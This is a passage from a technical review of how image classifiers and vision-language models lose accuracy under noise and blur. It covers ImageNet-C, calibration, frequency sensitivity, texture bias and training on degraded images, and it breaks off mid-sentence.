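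Motion blur in ImageNet-C has a similar limitation. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) points out that the benchmark only smears images along straight lines. A shaking hand moves a camera along a curved, uneven path, which produces a more complicated blur. The paper also raises a problem with the labels when a program must locate objects as well as name them. When a moving car blurs into a streak, the label "car" is still correct, but the car's outline is ambiguous.

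### Photographs with real blur

ImageNet-C is useful in practice only if networks that do well on artificial corruptions also do well on real ones. A 2020 study by Taori and colleagues suggested that performance on the two was largely unrelated. In response, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested the relationship directly. They searched Flickr for ImageNet category names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 categories, a set they called Real Blurry Images.

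The table compares errors on these photographs with the average error over ImageNet-C's four blurs. All of the networks are versions of ResNet-50.

| Training | Error, four ImageNet-C blurs | Error, Real Blurry Images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% |
| Pretraining on 14 million images | 59% | 54.8% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 45% | 51.7% |
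| Adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |

The same networks are best and worst on artificial and real blur, and only AugMix and DeepAugment, which are nearly tied, change places between the two columns. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that accuracy on ImageNet-C tracks accuracy on real corruptions.

The improvements were smaller on real blur than on artificial blur. Training with AugMix and DeepAugment together reduced the error by 20 points on artificial blur but by only 7 on real blur. AugMix alone reduced it by 11 points on artificial blur and 4 on real blur. A gain on ImageNet-C's blurs is therefore a reasonable sign that a method will help with real blur, but the benefit may be only a third to a half as large.

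The set also has only 1,000 photographs, so the sampling error on each figure is about 1.6 points, although comparisons between networks on the same photographs are somewhat more precise. No sharp versions of these photographs exist, so the 58.7 percent error of the ordinary ResNet-50 combines the effect of blur with whatever else made the photographs difficult. The search also favoured pictures that someone had described as blurry but still thought worth uploading. Real Blurry Images has no companion set of dim, grainy photographs, so its results do not show that ImageNet-C's shot noise tracks real photon noise. That link is more doubtful than the one for blur, because the benchmark applies photon statistics to gamma-encoded brightness values.

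The ranking of networks is stable in these results but changes in OpticsBench, perhaps because the two compared different sets of networks. The six versions of ResNet-50 in the table differ by as much as 29 points on artificial blur, and a change in the type of blur is unlikely to reverse gaps that large. OpticsBench compared 70 networks, many with similar scores, so small effects are enough to reorder them.

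*The Many Faces of Robustness* also tested the effect of changing the camera. The researchers trained networks to recognise types of business from Google Street View pictures of shop fronts, all taken with a newer camera system. ResNet-50's error was 27.2 percent on further pictures from the same system and 28.6 percent on pictures from an older one. The error rose to 56.7 percent on shop fronts in France photographed with the newer system. The researchers found no conspicuous and consistent visual sign of the older camera, which probably explains the small loss.

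### From AlexNet to a billion photographs

The networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested in 2019 were much more accurate than AlexNet on clean images, but they still misclassified most defocused ones. The next table adds larger networks and larger training sets from *The Many Faces of Robustness*. One network was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million labelled pictures in 21,000 categories. The network in the last row was pretrained to predict the hashtags of about a billion Instagram pictures. Both networks then learned the usual 1,000 ImageNet categories.

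| Network | Clean accuracy | Shot-noise CE | Defocus CE | Accuracy under defocus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 100 | 100 | 18% |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 91 | 89 | 27% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 82 | 75 | 39% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21K | 77.6% | 64 | 69 | 44% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 73 | 67 | 45% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 69 | 65 | 47% |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 82.2% | 50 | 53 | 57% |

The last column is an average over the five severities, calculated from the corruption error and AlexNet's average error of 82.0 percent. For shot noise, a corruption error of 50 means an average error of at most 50 percent, because AlexNet's error cannot exceed 100 percent.

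Larger networks helped with both degradations. Corruption error was 9 points lower for shot noise and 8 points lower for defocus with ResNet-152 than with ResNet-50. More training data helped more with noise than with defocus. ImageNet-21K lowered ResNet-50's corruption error by 18 points for shot noise but by only 6 for defocus, and raised its clean accuracy by just 1.5 points. The billion Instagram pictures also helped ResNeXt-101 more with noise, but they still reduced the accuracy lost to defocus from 33 percentage points to 26.

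The Instagram network counts as a clean-trained classifier because nobody deliberately added noise or blur to its training pictures. But those billion phone photographs surely include many taken in dim rooms or out of focus. Some of the network's advantage may therefore come from training on such images, which would make its training and test images differ less than they do for a network trained on ImageNet alone.

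Small differences in these scores deserve caution. *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports mCEs of 76.7 and 80.6 for two ResNet-50s trained with different code, a gap of about 4 points between networks with the same design. Larger networks did better with both versions of the code. In the second set of experiments, ResNet-152 reached 74.0 and the much deeper ResNet-500 reached 68.5.

### CLIP, DINOv2 and multimodal models

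More recent tests show much smaller losses, but they also use milder corruptions. The strengths that Liu and colleagues used in 2026 do not correspond to ImageNet-C's severities, so DINOv2's loss of 4.4 points under defocus and CLIP's loss of 8.3 are not comparable with the Instagram network's loss of 26.

A fairer comparison is between a model's error rate on blurred images and its own error rate on clean ones. Under defocus, DINOv2's error rate on ImageNet rose by a third, from 13.4 to 17.8 percent, and CLIP's rose by about a quarter, from 31.6 to 39.9 percent. Frosted-glass blur raised CLIP's error rate by 9.4 points, slightly more than defocus did.

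Food pictures proved harder. Liu and colleagues also tested both models on Food101, a collection of 101 kinds of dish.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92.0% | 86.6% | 81.7% | 82.9% |
| DINOv2 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 87.0% | 87.3% |

Defocus more than doubled the error rate of both models. Blur does more harm here than on ImageNet, perhaps because dishes often have similar outlines on a plate but differ in fine texture. The loss depends on the task as well as the model, so an ImageNet figure may poorly predict the loss in an application that depends on fine detail.

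Model size no longer has a uniform effect either. Liu and colleagues measured how far a model's embedding, the list of numbers with which it represents a picture, moves when the picture changes. In the DINOv2 family, the larger model's embedding moved less under every perturbation. In the CLIP family, the larger models' embeddings generally moved more than those of the smaller models. A larger CLIP model may still classify degraded pictures more accurately, because embedding movement is not a measure of accuracy.

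Many systems newer than CLIP (2021) and DINOv2 (2023) combine an image network with a language model, so that users can ask questions about a picture. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested two that fit on a single consumer graphics card: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, and Hugging Face's much smaller SmolVLM2-500M. When Erol applied Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels to 100 pictures on which both models had answered correctly, each model's accuracy fell by 3 percentage points.

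This is reassuring only up to a point. With 100 pictures, a measured loss of 3 points is compatible with a true loss of anywhere from about 1 to 8. The blur was also weaker than its label suggests. Erol used a kernel of 5 × 5 pixels, which cuts the Gaussian off at 2 pixels from the centre, or one standard deviation. After the cut, the remaining weights have a standard deviation of only

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(0.883)(1^2) + 2(0.607)(2^2)}{1 + 2(0.883) + 2(0.607)}} \approx 1.3 \text{ pixels}.$$

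Erol's blur, with a σ of 1.3 pixels, is closer to severity 1 of ImageNet-C's Gaussian blur (σ = 1) than to severity 2 (σ = 2), the level Erol equates it with. The images came from two collections of everyday photographs, typically about 640 pixels wide. If Erol blurred them at full size, σ was about 0.2 percent of the image width. That is less than half the relative blur at ImageNet-C's severity 1, where σ is 1 pixel in an image 224 pixels wide.

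The same study also compared Qwen models with and without compressed weights, and found that 4-bit compression added 3 points of sensitivity to blur. That is about three pictures in a sample of this size, so the result is worth checking on a larger set. Erol also cites two broader studies. In a benchmark with 14 visual corruptions, the robustness of multimodal models was only weakly related to their accuracy. Tu and colleagues evaluated 84 CLIP models and found that the design of the image network strongly affects sensitivity to blur.

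The newest shot-noise scores in this comparison come from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), because Erol did not test noise, and Liu and colleagues tested Gaussian noise but not shot noise. Gaussian noise is an imperfect substitute for shot noise because it is equally strong in bright and dark areas. However, noise corruptions overlap strongly, which suggests that a model that tolerates one will probably tolerate the other.

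### Confidence and calibration

A wrong answer does less harm if the classifier also gives it a low probability, because a person can then check the image or take another exposure. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: among all the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80 percent, 80 percent should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gaps,

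$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\big|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$. Zero is perfect.

The one-pixel sensor from the previous section shows how photon noise can worsen calibration. A classifier that gives every answer a confidence of 100 percent is perfectly calibrated on the sensor's clean data, because it is always right. Under shot noise, with its threshold at 5.5, it is right 76.9 percent of the time. If its confidence stays at 100 percent, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.23.

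The best possible classifier for the noisy counts would adjust its confidence to each count. Its average confidence would be 85.3 percent, equal to its accuracy, and its ECE would be zero. Noise therefore does not have to cause miscalibration. The overconfident classifier is miscalibrated because its confidence does not adjust for the noise, and a calibration test on clean images would not have detected this.

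Real networks are less extreme than this one, but they tend to err in the same direction. Erol cites earlier findings that modern deep networks and multimodal models such as GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision are systematically overconfident. On unblurred pictures, Erol measured an average ECE of 0.265 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.329 for SmolVLM2-500M. On a set of questions about photographs, Qwen's confidence stayed at about 99.9 percent although only 55.6 percent of its answers were correct. When SmolVLM2 described pictures, however, its confidence was far below its measured accuracy, partly because the scoring method penalised long answers and partly, perhaps, because the test counted a description as correct if it shared a single content word with the reference.

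Erol calculated confidence from the probabilities a model assigned to each piece of its answer. These depend on how predictable the wording is as well as how certain the content is, which could explain some of the mismatch. Even so, a score that is nearly the same for right and wrong answers on clear images is unlikely to give a useful warning on blurred ones. For a camera system that relies on confidence to reject bad images, the relevant test is the ECE on labelled images with that camera's noise and blur.

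## How noise and blur disturb the network's features

Errors on degraded images begin in the network's first layer, where small filters respond to edges, stripes and patches of colour. Later layers combine these responses, called features, to detect larger patterns such as fur or wheels. Noise makes the first filters respond to detail that is not in the scene, and blur removes detail they would otherwise respond to.

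### One edge filter under noise and blur

The simplest edge filter has the weights (−1, 1), so it subtracts each pixel's brightness from its right-hand neighbour's. Its response is 0 on an evenly grey patch and 0.5 where brightness rises by 0.5 from one pixel to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A filter with weights $w_i$ turns independent pixel noise of variance $s^2$ into output noise of variance $s^2 \sum_i w_i^2$. A blur applied after the noise reduces it, but the edge filter raises its standard deviation to $\sqrt{2}\,s$. The strongest shot noise in ImageNet-C has $s = 0.41$ at mid-grey before clipping, so the edge filter's response to a flat mid-grey patch has a standard deviation of 0.58.

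These responses are as often negative as positive, so they would cancel if a later layer averaged them over a large area. But most convolutional networks first rectify them, replacing every negative value with zero. If the noise is roughly Gaussian, the average response is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.23.$$

Averaging over a larger area reduces the scatter around this value but not the value. An exact calculation with the clipped photon counts gives 0.19, so the Gaussian approximation is reasonable even here.

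Now suppose the patch has one-pixel stripes that alternate between 0.25 and 0.75. On the clean image, the rectified response alternates between 0.5 and 0 and averages 0.25. The three-pixel blur from the earlier example turns the stripes into even grey, so the response falls to zero. The table gives the average rectified response in each case, using the Gaussian approximation for noise.

| Patch | Clean | Noisy | Blurred |
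|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| One-pixel stripes | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0 |

On clean images, later layers could treat any average above 0.12 as a sign of stripes. Noise would then make a flat wall count as striped, and blur would make a striped shirt count as plain. The noisy patches still differ by 0.08, so a network could learn to separate them over a large enough area. No later layer can separate the blurred patches, because they are identical.

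A threshold can suppress some of the false signal. If a unit subtracts 0.5 before rectification, its average response to the noisy grey patch falls to 0.06, but it then misses every true edge weaker than 0.5. Training on clean images does little to favor such a threshold, because those images contain little noise to suppress. Batch normalization could subtract a constant false signal, but its stored statistics come from clean images and so don't include that signal.

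Edge filters are especially vulnerable because they amplify fine detail. The (−1, 1) filter multiplies the contrast of stripes with frequency $f$ by $2\sin(\pi f)$, which is 2 for one-pixel stripes and 0.39 for eight-pixel stripes. It therefore responds most strongly at the frequencies where photographs usually have the least contrast and where blur removes the most.

### Sensitivity to each spatial frequency

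A trained network contains thousands of filters, so its overall sensitivity is hard to calculate from the weights. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured it directly. They added a single stripe pattern to each test image,

$$x' = x \pm v\,U_{ij},$$

where $U_{ij}$ is a pattern with one frequency and direction, $v$ sets its strength, and the sign is random. They recorded the error rate for each pattern and plotted the results as a map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre. Because every pattern had the same total energy, differences in the map reflect the network's sensitivity and not the size of the change.

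The CIFAR-10 test used $v$ = 4, a typical change of 0.125 per colour value. The clean-trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave a similar map with a typical change of about 0.07, and some patterns reduced its accuracy to below 30 percent.

Yin and colleagues then trained one network on images with Gaussian noise and another on adversarial images. Both were much less sensitive to high frequencies than the clean-trained network and somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest. To check this, the researchers added noise only in a narrow band of low frequencies. The clean-trained network made less than half as many errors on these images as the other two.

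They also placed a fixed filter in front of the network: a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, or a high-pass filter, which removes the coarsest detail. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities. It includes fog because fog mostly affects low frequencies.

| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Defocus blur | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 68% | 73% | 85% | 90% |
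| With Gaussian noise | 94% | 92% | 79% | 84% | 72% |
| Adversarial | 87% | 83% | 82% | 84% | 73% |
| With low-pass filter | 92% | 74% | 89% | 91% | 82% |
| With high-pass filter | 94% | 54% | 65% | 75% | 88% |

In these experiments, the researchers changed what the network could learn from and measured the effect. Removing fine detail from the training images improved accuracy under both noise and blur, and removing coarse detail reduced it. Reliance on fine detail is therefore probably a cause of both kinds of error. The result is less clear for blur, however, because the low-pass filter that removed the fine detail is itself a form of blur. The network may have improved partly because blurred images were familiar from training.

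Yin and colleagues found that, across the whole benchmark, the benefit of noise training and adversarial training correlated positively with the share of a corruption's energy at high frequencies. But matching a corruption's frequencies is not enough to make a network robust to it. When they trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74 to 46 percent.

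The sensitivity maps also describe noise better than blur. Noise adds patterns that have nothing to do with the picture, as the test does. Blur changes the component $X(f)$ of the picture at frequency $f$ by

$$-\big(1-\text{MTF}(f)\big)\,X(f),$$

so it only weakens patterns that are already there. A network might tolerate an added stripe pattern and still fail when the stripes of a zebra disappear.

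Fine detail carries information about the label. Networks that Yin and colleagues trained and tested on severely high-pass-filtered ImageNet pictures reached about 50 percent accuracy, although people could barely see anything in the pictures. With severe low-pass filtering, which left only blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30 percent. Both fine and coarse information are therefore useful, but these results don't show how much a network trained on unfiltered images relies on each.

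Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that a neural network's frequency sensitivity depends on the dataset, the training method and the network's design. They calculated this sensitivity from the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel. When they added a term to the training objective that altered the sensitivity, accuracy on robustness tests improved.

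### Texture bias and its limits

Fine detail includes most of an object's texture, so a network that relies on texture might fail under blur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this reliance by using software to repaint a photograph of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. ResNet-50 classified that picture as "Indian elephant", with a probability of 64 percent.

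The full test had 1,280 such pictures in 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96 percent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 43 percent for AlexNet, 22 percent for ResNet-50 and 17 percent for VGG-16.

To change this preference, the researchers built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels reached 70 percent top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet but 10 percent on the stylized version. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the stylized pictures reached 79 percent and chose the shape in 81 percent of the conflicting pictures.

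This network's error fell on noise but rose on defocus blur, which suggests that texture bias is not the main cause of blur errors. The table gives corruption errors on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

| ResNet-50 training images | Clean accuracy | Shot-noise CE | Defocus CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 82 | 75 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 73 | 89 |
| Both | 74.6% | 67 | 70 |

Part of the increase comes from the stylized network's lower accuracy on clean pictures, but the stylized network also loses a larger share of its accuracy under defocus. The ordinary network averages about 39 percent accuracy under defocus, which is 51 percent of its clean accuracy. The stylized network averages about 27 percent, which is 45 percent of its clean accuracy. In a separate test with the 16 categories, low-pass filtering was the only distortion under which the stylized network did worse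 than the ordinary one.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain unusually strong high frequencies and that the stylized network relies on sharp edges. This reliance would make the network vulnerable to blur. Blurring a sharp boundary with σ = 2 pixels spreads the change in brightness over several pixels and reduces the edge filter's largest response to about 20 percent of its original value. The outline is still visible, but a network that finds it with narrow edge filters receives a much weaker signal, so relying on shape protects against blur only if the network can detect shape from coarse detail.

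Erol, citing Geirhos and colleagues, claims that texture bias makes vision models particularly sensitive to blur. The network trained on stylized images does not support this, since its shape bias rose from 22 to 81 percent while its performance under blur got worse. Training on both stylized and ordinary images reduced the defocus error by 5 points, but reduced the shot-noise error by 15.

Even the gain under noise may not come from shape bias, because *Stylized* training also exposes the network to many different textures, which could improve robustness by itself. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) separated the two explanations by training networks on edge maps, which contain outlines but little texture. These networks became more shape-biased but not consistently more robust to corruptions. Training on stylized pictures did improve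 robustness considerably, including under Gaussian blur. The gain therefore probably comes from the variety of the training pictures, with shape bias as a side effect.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Another explanation treats each image as a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value of each pixel. The decision boundary is the surface that separates images the classifier labels differently. Noise causes an error when it pushes an image across this surface.

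For a linear classifier, the boundary is flat, and the decision depends on a single weighted sum of the pixels, like the response of one large filter. If the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, Gaussian noise changes this sum with standard deviation $s$. For an image at distance $d$ from the boundary, the error rate is therefore

$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{s}\right), \qquad\text{or}\qquad d = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

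where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than $t$.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works through an example with $s$ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent, which puts the boundary 0.23 away from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a typical noisy copy lies $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$ away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. Almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and does no harm, so a network can tolerate strong random noise and still fail on a tiny adversarial change.

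A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so Ford and colleagues checked whether the formula still held. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1 percent of noisy copies. They then followed the network's gradients to search for the nearest misclassified image. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the relationship between the two measurements was close to what the formula predicts for a linear boundary.

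The agreement was not exact for every image. At $s$ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1 percent of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula puts the boundary with that category at a distance of 0.246, and the search found an image labelled as a poodle at 0.189. But another search found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

The agreement across test images is a correlation, but Ford and colleagues also changed how the networks were trained. Training with noise or adversarial examples increased both the average distance to the boundary and the amount of noise the networks tolerated. The exception was a network for handwritten digits that adversarial training had made robust to tiny changes. Its accuracy under Gaussian noise with $s$ = 0.3 was 78 percent, compared with 97 percent for the ordinarily trained network.

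Shot noise requires a small change to the formula, because its variance depends on brightness. With $c$ expected photons in a white pixel, and before clipping, the variance of the weighted sum is

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i w_i^2\,x_i.$$

Noise in a bright pixel therefore affects the decision more than noise in a dark one with the same weight. The error rate then depends on both an image's distance from the boundary and its brightness where the weights are large, so two images equally far from the boundary can have different error rates.

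An image's distance from the decision boundary is not enough to predict whether blur will cause an error, because the direction of the change also matters. A Gaussian blur of fixed width always changes a given image in the same way. Suppose a linear classifier answers "cat" when its score is positive, and noise changes the score with a standard deviation of 1. In one photograph of a cat, coarse detail contributes −1 to the score and fine detail +3. In another, each contributes +1. Both photographs score 2, so they are equally far from the boundary and have the same error rate under noise, 2.3 percent. A blur that removes all the fine detail changes the scores to −1 and +1, so the classifier gets only the first photograph wrong.

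This may explain why training on noise did little to improve accuracy under blur in the tests by Ford and colleagues. Training Inception v3 on Gaussian noise raised its ImageNet-C accuracy from 39 to 68 percent under shot noise, but only from 40 to 43 percent under defocus. On CIFAR-10-C, it is unclear whether noise training helps or hurts accuracy under Gaussian blur. Accuracy rose by 6 points in the tests by Yin and colleagues and fell by 1 point in those by Ford and colleagues, although both groups used the same network design and range of training noise.

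The formula also assumes that the noise in each pixel is independent of the noise in the others. JPEG compression breaks this assumption because it alters whole blocks of pixels together. The noise-trained Inception v3 was 57 percent accurate on the most severe Gaussian noise when the images were not compressed after the noise was added. Its accuracy was only 10 percent on the benchmark's compressed files, although people can hardly see the difference.

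### Transformers and CLIP embeddings

The experiments on texture and frequency used convolutional networks. Vision transformers start with larger patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, so a single first-layer filter can average 256 values per colour and reduce independent noise by a factor of 16. This could be one reason transformers in the CLIP family produce steadier outputs than ResNets of similar size, but comparing the two designs does not test this explanation. Making a network larger does not reliably help either, since Wang and colleagues found very little further gain in robustness above 100 million parameters.

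CLIP still loses a lot of accuracy under strong corruption. *BATCLIP* (2024) reports that the accuracy of both ResNet and vision transformer versions of CLIP fell as severity increased, and that even severity 1 caused a noticeable drop for most corruptions. *Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) reports that at severity 5 on ImageNet-C, the larger ViT-L/14 version reached only 29 percent accuracy on shot noise and 35 percent on defocus blur.

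CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest. Liu and colleagues applied a corruption to a picture at several strengths and measured how far its embedding moved, using the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius increased. This is a correlation, but training models to keep the embeddings closer together also improved robustness, without reducing the models' usefulness on other tasks.

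Bao and colleagues looked at how the embeddings of many pictures are arranged. They measured two variances:

- the variance between classes, which is the average squared distance from each class's mean embedding to the mean of all embeddings
- the variance within classes, which is the average squared distance from each picture's embedding to the mean of its own class

Bao and colleagues found that the variance of image embeddings, both between classes and within them, shrank as severity increased for every corruption they tested. The embeddings of corrupted pictures became more alike, whether or not the pictures showed the same kind of object. They call this embedding variance collapse. Across 76 combinations of corruption and severity on CIFAR-100-C, including clean images, accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the variance between classes and 0.86 with the variance within them.

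They explain the collapse with a simplified model of two equally common classes. Before the final step, an embedding contains a class signal with squared length $A$, other image content with squared length $B$, a shift that is the same for every corrupted picture, and random noise. At corruption strength $t$, the last two have squared lengths $t^2D$ and $t^2N$. CLIP then scales every embedding to length 1, which gives

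$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{A}{A+B+t^2(D+N)}, \qquad V_{\text{within}} = \frac{B+t^2N}{A+B+t^2(D+N)}.$$

In an invented example with $A$ = 4 and $B$ = 12, the variances on clean images are 0.25 between classes and 0.75 within them. If corruption adds a common shift with a squared length of 12 and random noise with a squared length of 4, the variances fall to 0.125 and 0.5. If it adds only random noise, with a squared length of 16, the variance between classes again falls to 0.125, but the variance within classes rises to 0.875. In this model, both variances can shrink only if the corruption adds something common to all the images.

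The edge filter suggests how noise could produce that common part. Rectification turns random pixel errors into a false signal with nearly the same average in every evenly lit region. Blur weakens the fine-detail features of every picture, which could also push the embeddings in a common direction. Bao and colleagues did not trace the shift back to particular filters, so both explanations are untested.

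A smaller variance does not by itself cause errors. Scaling an embedding to length 1 multiplies its similarity to every phrase by the same factor, so the answers keep the same ranking. A shared shift changes the answer only if it brings the picture closer to some phrases than to others. The correlation of 0.98 may therefore arise because stronger corruption both shrinks the variances and makes the class signal harder to detect.

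Bao and colleagues also adjusted weights in CLIP's layer normalization, which rescales each picture's activations separately. This increased the variance between groups of pictures that CLIP labeled the same. The variance between the true classes and the accuracy also rose. At severity 5 on CIFAR-100-C, accuracy rose from 21 to 31 percent under shot noise and from 43 to 51 percent under defocus blur. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, but the gain cannot be credited to the variance alone, because the method also adjusts the phrase embeddings and the new weights affect more than the variance.

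*Uniformity First* (2025) found that changing only the prompts did not recover the accuracy CLIP loses on ImageNet-C. It tested prompts that named the corruption, such as "a photo of a cat corrupted by" followed by the corruption's name, and an average of 80 general prompts. The paper concludes that CLIP does not represent image quality well enough. The prompts that named the corruption may also have failed for a simpler reason. If naming the corruption moves every prompt's embedding by about the same amount in the same direction, every category's score changes about equally, and the image keeps the same wrong label.

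## Training on noisy and blurred images

The one-pixel sensor's clean-trained classifier made its avoidable errors at counts of 4 and 5, which never occurred in its training data. Adding noisy readings provides examples of these counts. Suppose half of the training readings are clean and half contain shot noise. Every threshold between 2 and 6 classifies the clean half perfectly, so the noisy half determines which of them is best, and that is 3.5. This threshold reduces the error under shot noise from 23.1 to 14.7 percent and keeps the error on clean readings at zero.

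Training on altered copies of the images is called data augmentation. If a share ρ of the images stays clean, the network trains on the distribution

$$p_{\text{train}}(x', y) = \rho\, p_s(x', y) + (1-\rho)\int q(x' \mid x)\, p_s(x, y)\, dx.$$

This distribution is wider than the source distribution because it includes both clean and degraded images. Its designer chooses the kinds of degradation in $q$, their strengths, and the share ρ. The program usually draws a new random degradation each time it uses an image, so the same noise rarely repeats. When $q$ matches the camera's degradation, the training data include images like the target images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness. It is harder to determine how much augmentation helps when the camera's degradation differs from the one in training.

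### Transfer from one degradation to another

*Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* reports an early test with blurred images. The researchers took a VGG-16 trained on sharp ImageNet images and trained it for three more epochs (passes through the training set) on different mixtures of sharp and blurred images. The table gives top-5 accuracy in percent, with defocus radii in pixels.

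| Test images | Before | Sharp + defocus 8 | Sharp + defocus 2, 4, 6, 8 | Defocus 8 only | Sharp + camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 91.0 | 90.6 | 16.1 | 90.6 |
| Defocus 4 | 81.5 | 85.4 | 89.4 | 67.0 | 87.8 |
| Defocus 8 | 61.0 | 87.9 | 87.0 | 88.4 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 60.5 | 88.8 |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 28.0 | 88.5 |

Training on defocus blur improved accuracy on images blurred by camera shake but slightly reduced it on images blurred by straight horizontal motion. The researchers suggest that motion blur removes detail along only one direction, so its statistics differ from those of a round defocus disc. Training on camera shake, simulated with 10,000 random curved paths, improved accuracy on every blur in the table, including defocus.

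The fifth column shows why some training images should stay clean. Leaving out sharp images raised accuracy by half a point on the blur used in training but lowered it by 75 points on sharp images. Keeping 20 percent of the training images sharp was enough to prevent this loss in the mixture with four defocus radii.

These blurs were moderate. The radii apply to images whose shorter side was 384 pixels. The program then shrank that side to 256 pixels, which reduced a radius of 8 to about 5.3, between severities 2 and 3 of ImageNet-C's defocus blur.

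The results for noise were much worse. Geirhos trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on 16 categories, some on images with uniform noise and others on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two noises look similar to people, but a network trained on one was close to chance on the other. Training on eight kinds of image that excluded one of these noises raised accuracy on the excluded noise to only 11 to 14 percent. Chance was 6.25 percent, and a network trained on the excluded noise exceeded 70 percent.

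Mu and Gilmer ran their motion-blur experiment on digits for each of their 31 corruptions, training on the other 30 each time. Average accuracy on the omitted corruption rose only from 90.4 to 91.7 percent. For glass blur it rose from 94.0 to 96.1 percent. For shot noise it fell from 98.3 to 98.1 percent, even though the other 30 corruptions included speckle noise. Training on shot noise itself gave 99.1 percent.

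The small average gain also combines large changes in both directions. Accuracy rose from 56 to 87 percent on shifted digits but fell from 91 to 75 percent on digits with an inverted stripe. Training on many corruptions can therefore reduce accuracy on a new one.

### Gaussian noise at the right strength

In contrast to these results, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that the benefit of training on plain noise did carry over to other corruptions. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, they took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. They tuned the noise's standard deviation $s$ and found that the best value was near 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

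That noise is strong, although clipping reduces its standard deviation to about 0.36 at mid-grey. The strongest shot noise in ImageNet-C has a similar standard deviation after clipping, about 0.34.

Training with Gaussian noise raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2 to 49.4 percent. Part of that gain is unsurprising, because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions and resembles two others. On the 12 corruptions that are not noise, accuracy rose from 42.3 to 47.1 percent. Training with speckle noise, which is outside the main 15, raised average accuracy to 46.4 percent after only 10 epochs.

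Several differences could explain why earlier attempts failed. Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos used far stronger noise. Ford and colleagues, whose noise training barely helped with defocus, trained a different network, Inception v3, from random weights. They also added noise to every image, varying its strength randomly between zero and a maximum.

Rusak and colleagues tested two of these differences. Training ResNet-50 on noisy images gave worse results when it started from random weights than when it started from an already trained network. Drawing $s$ from ImageNet-C's five strengths, 0.08 to 0.38, gave 45.2 percent accuracy on the non-noise corruptions, about 2 points less than using the single value of 0.5. These tests do not show how much each difference contributed to the earlier failures.

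The benefit of noise training also varied with the type of corruption. Accuracy rose from 39 to 47 percent under defocus, from 27 to 38 percent under glass blur and from 45 to 55 percent under pixelation, but only from 39 to 43 percent under motion blur. It did not change under low contrast and fell from 46 to 44 percent under fog, in line with the frequency trade-off that Yin and colleagues found. The largest gains were mostly under corruptions that damage fine texture.

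### Learning the most harmful noise

Gaussian noise has a fixed shape, and some other distribution of the same strength might expose more of a classifier's weaknesses. Rusak and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a noise generator, against the classifier. If $f$ is the classifier, $g$ the generator, $z$ a set of random numbers and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong answer, the two networks pursue

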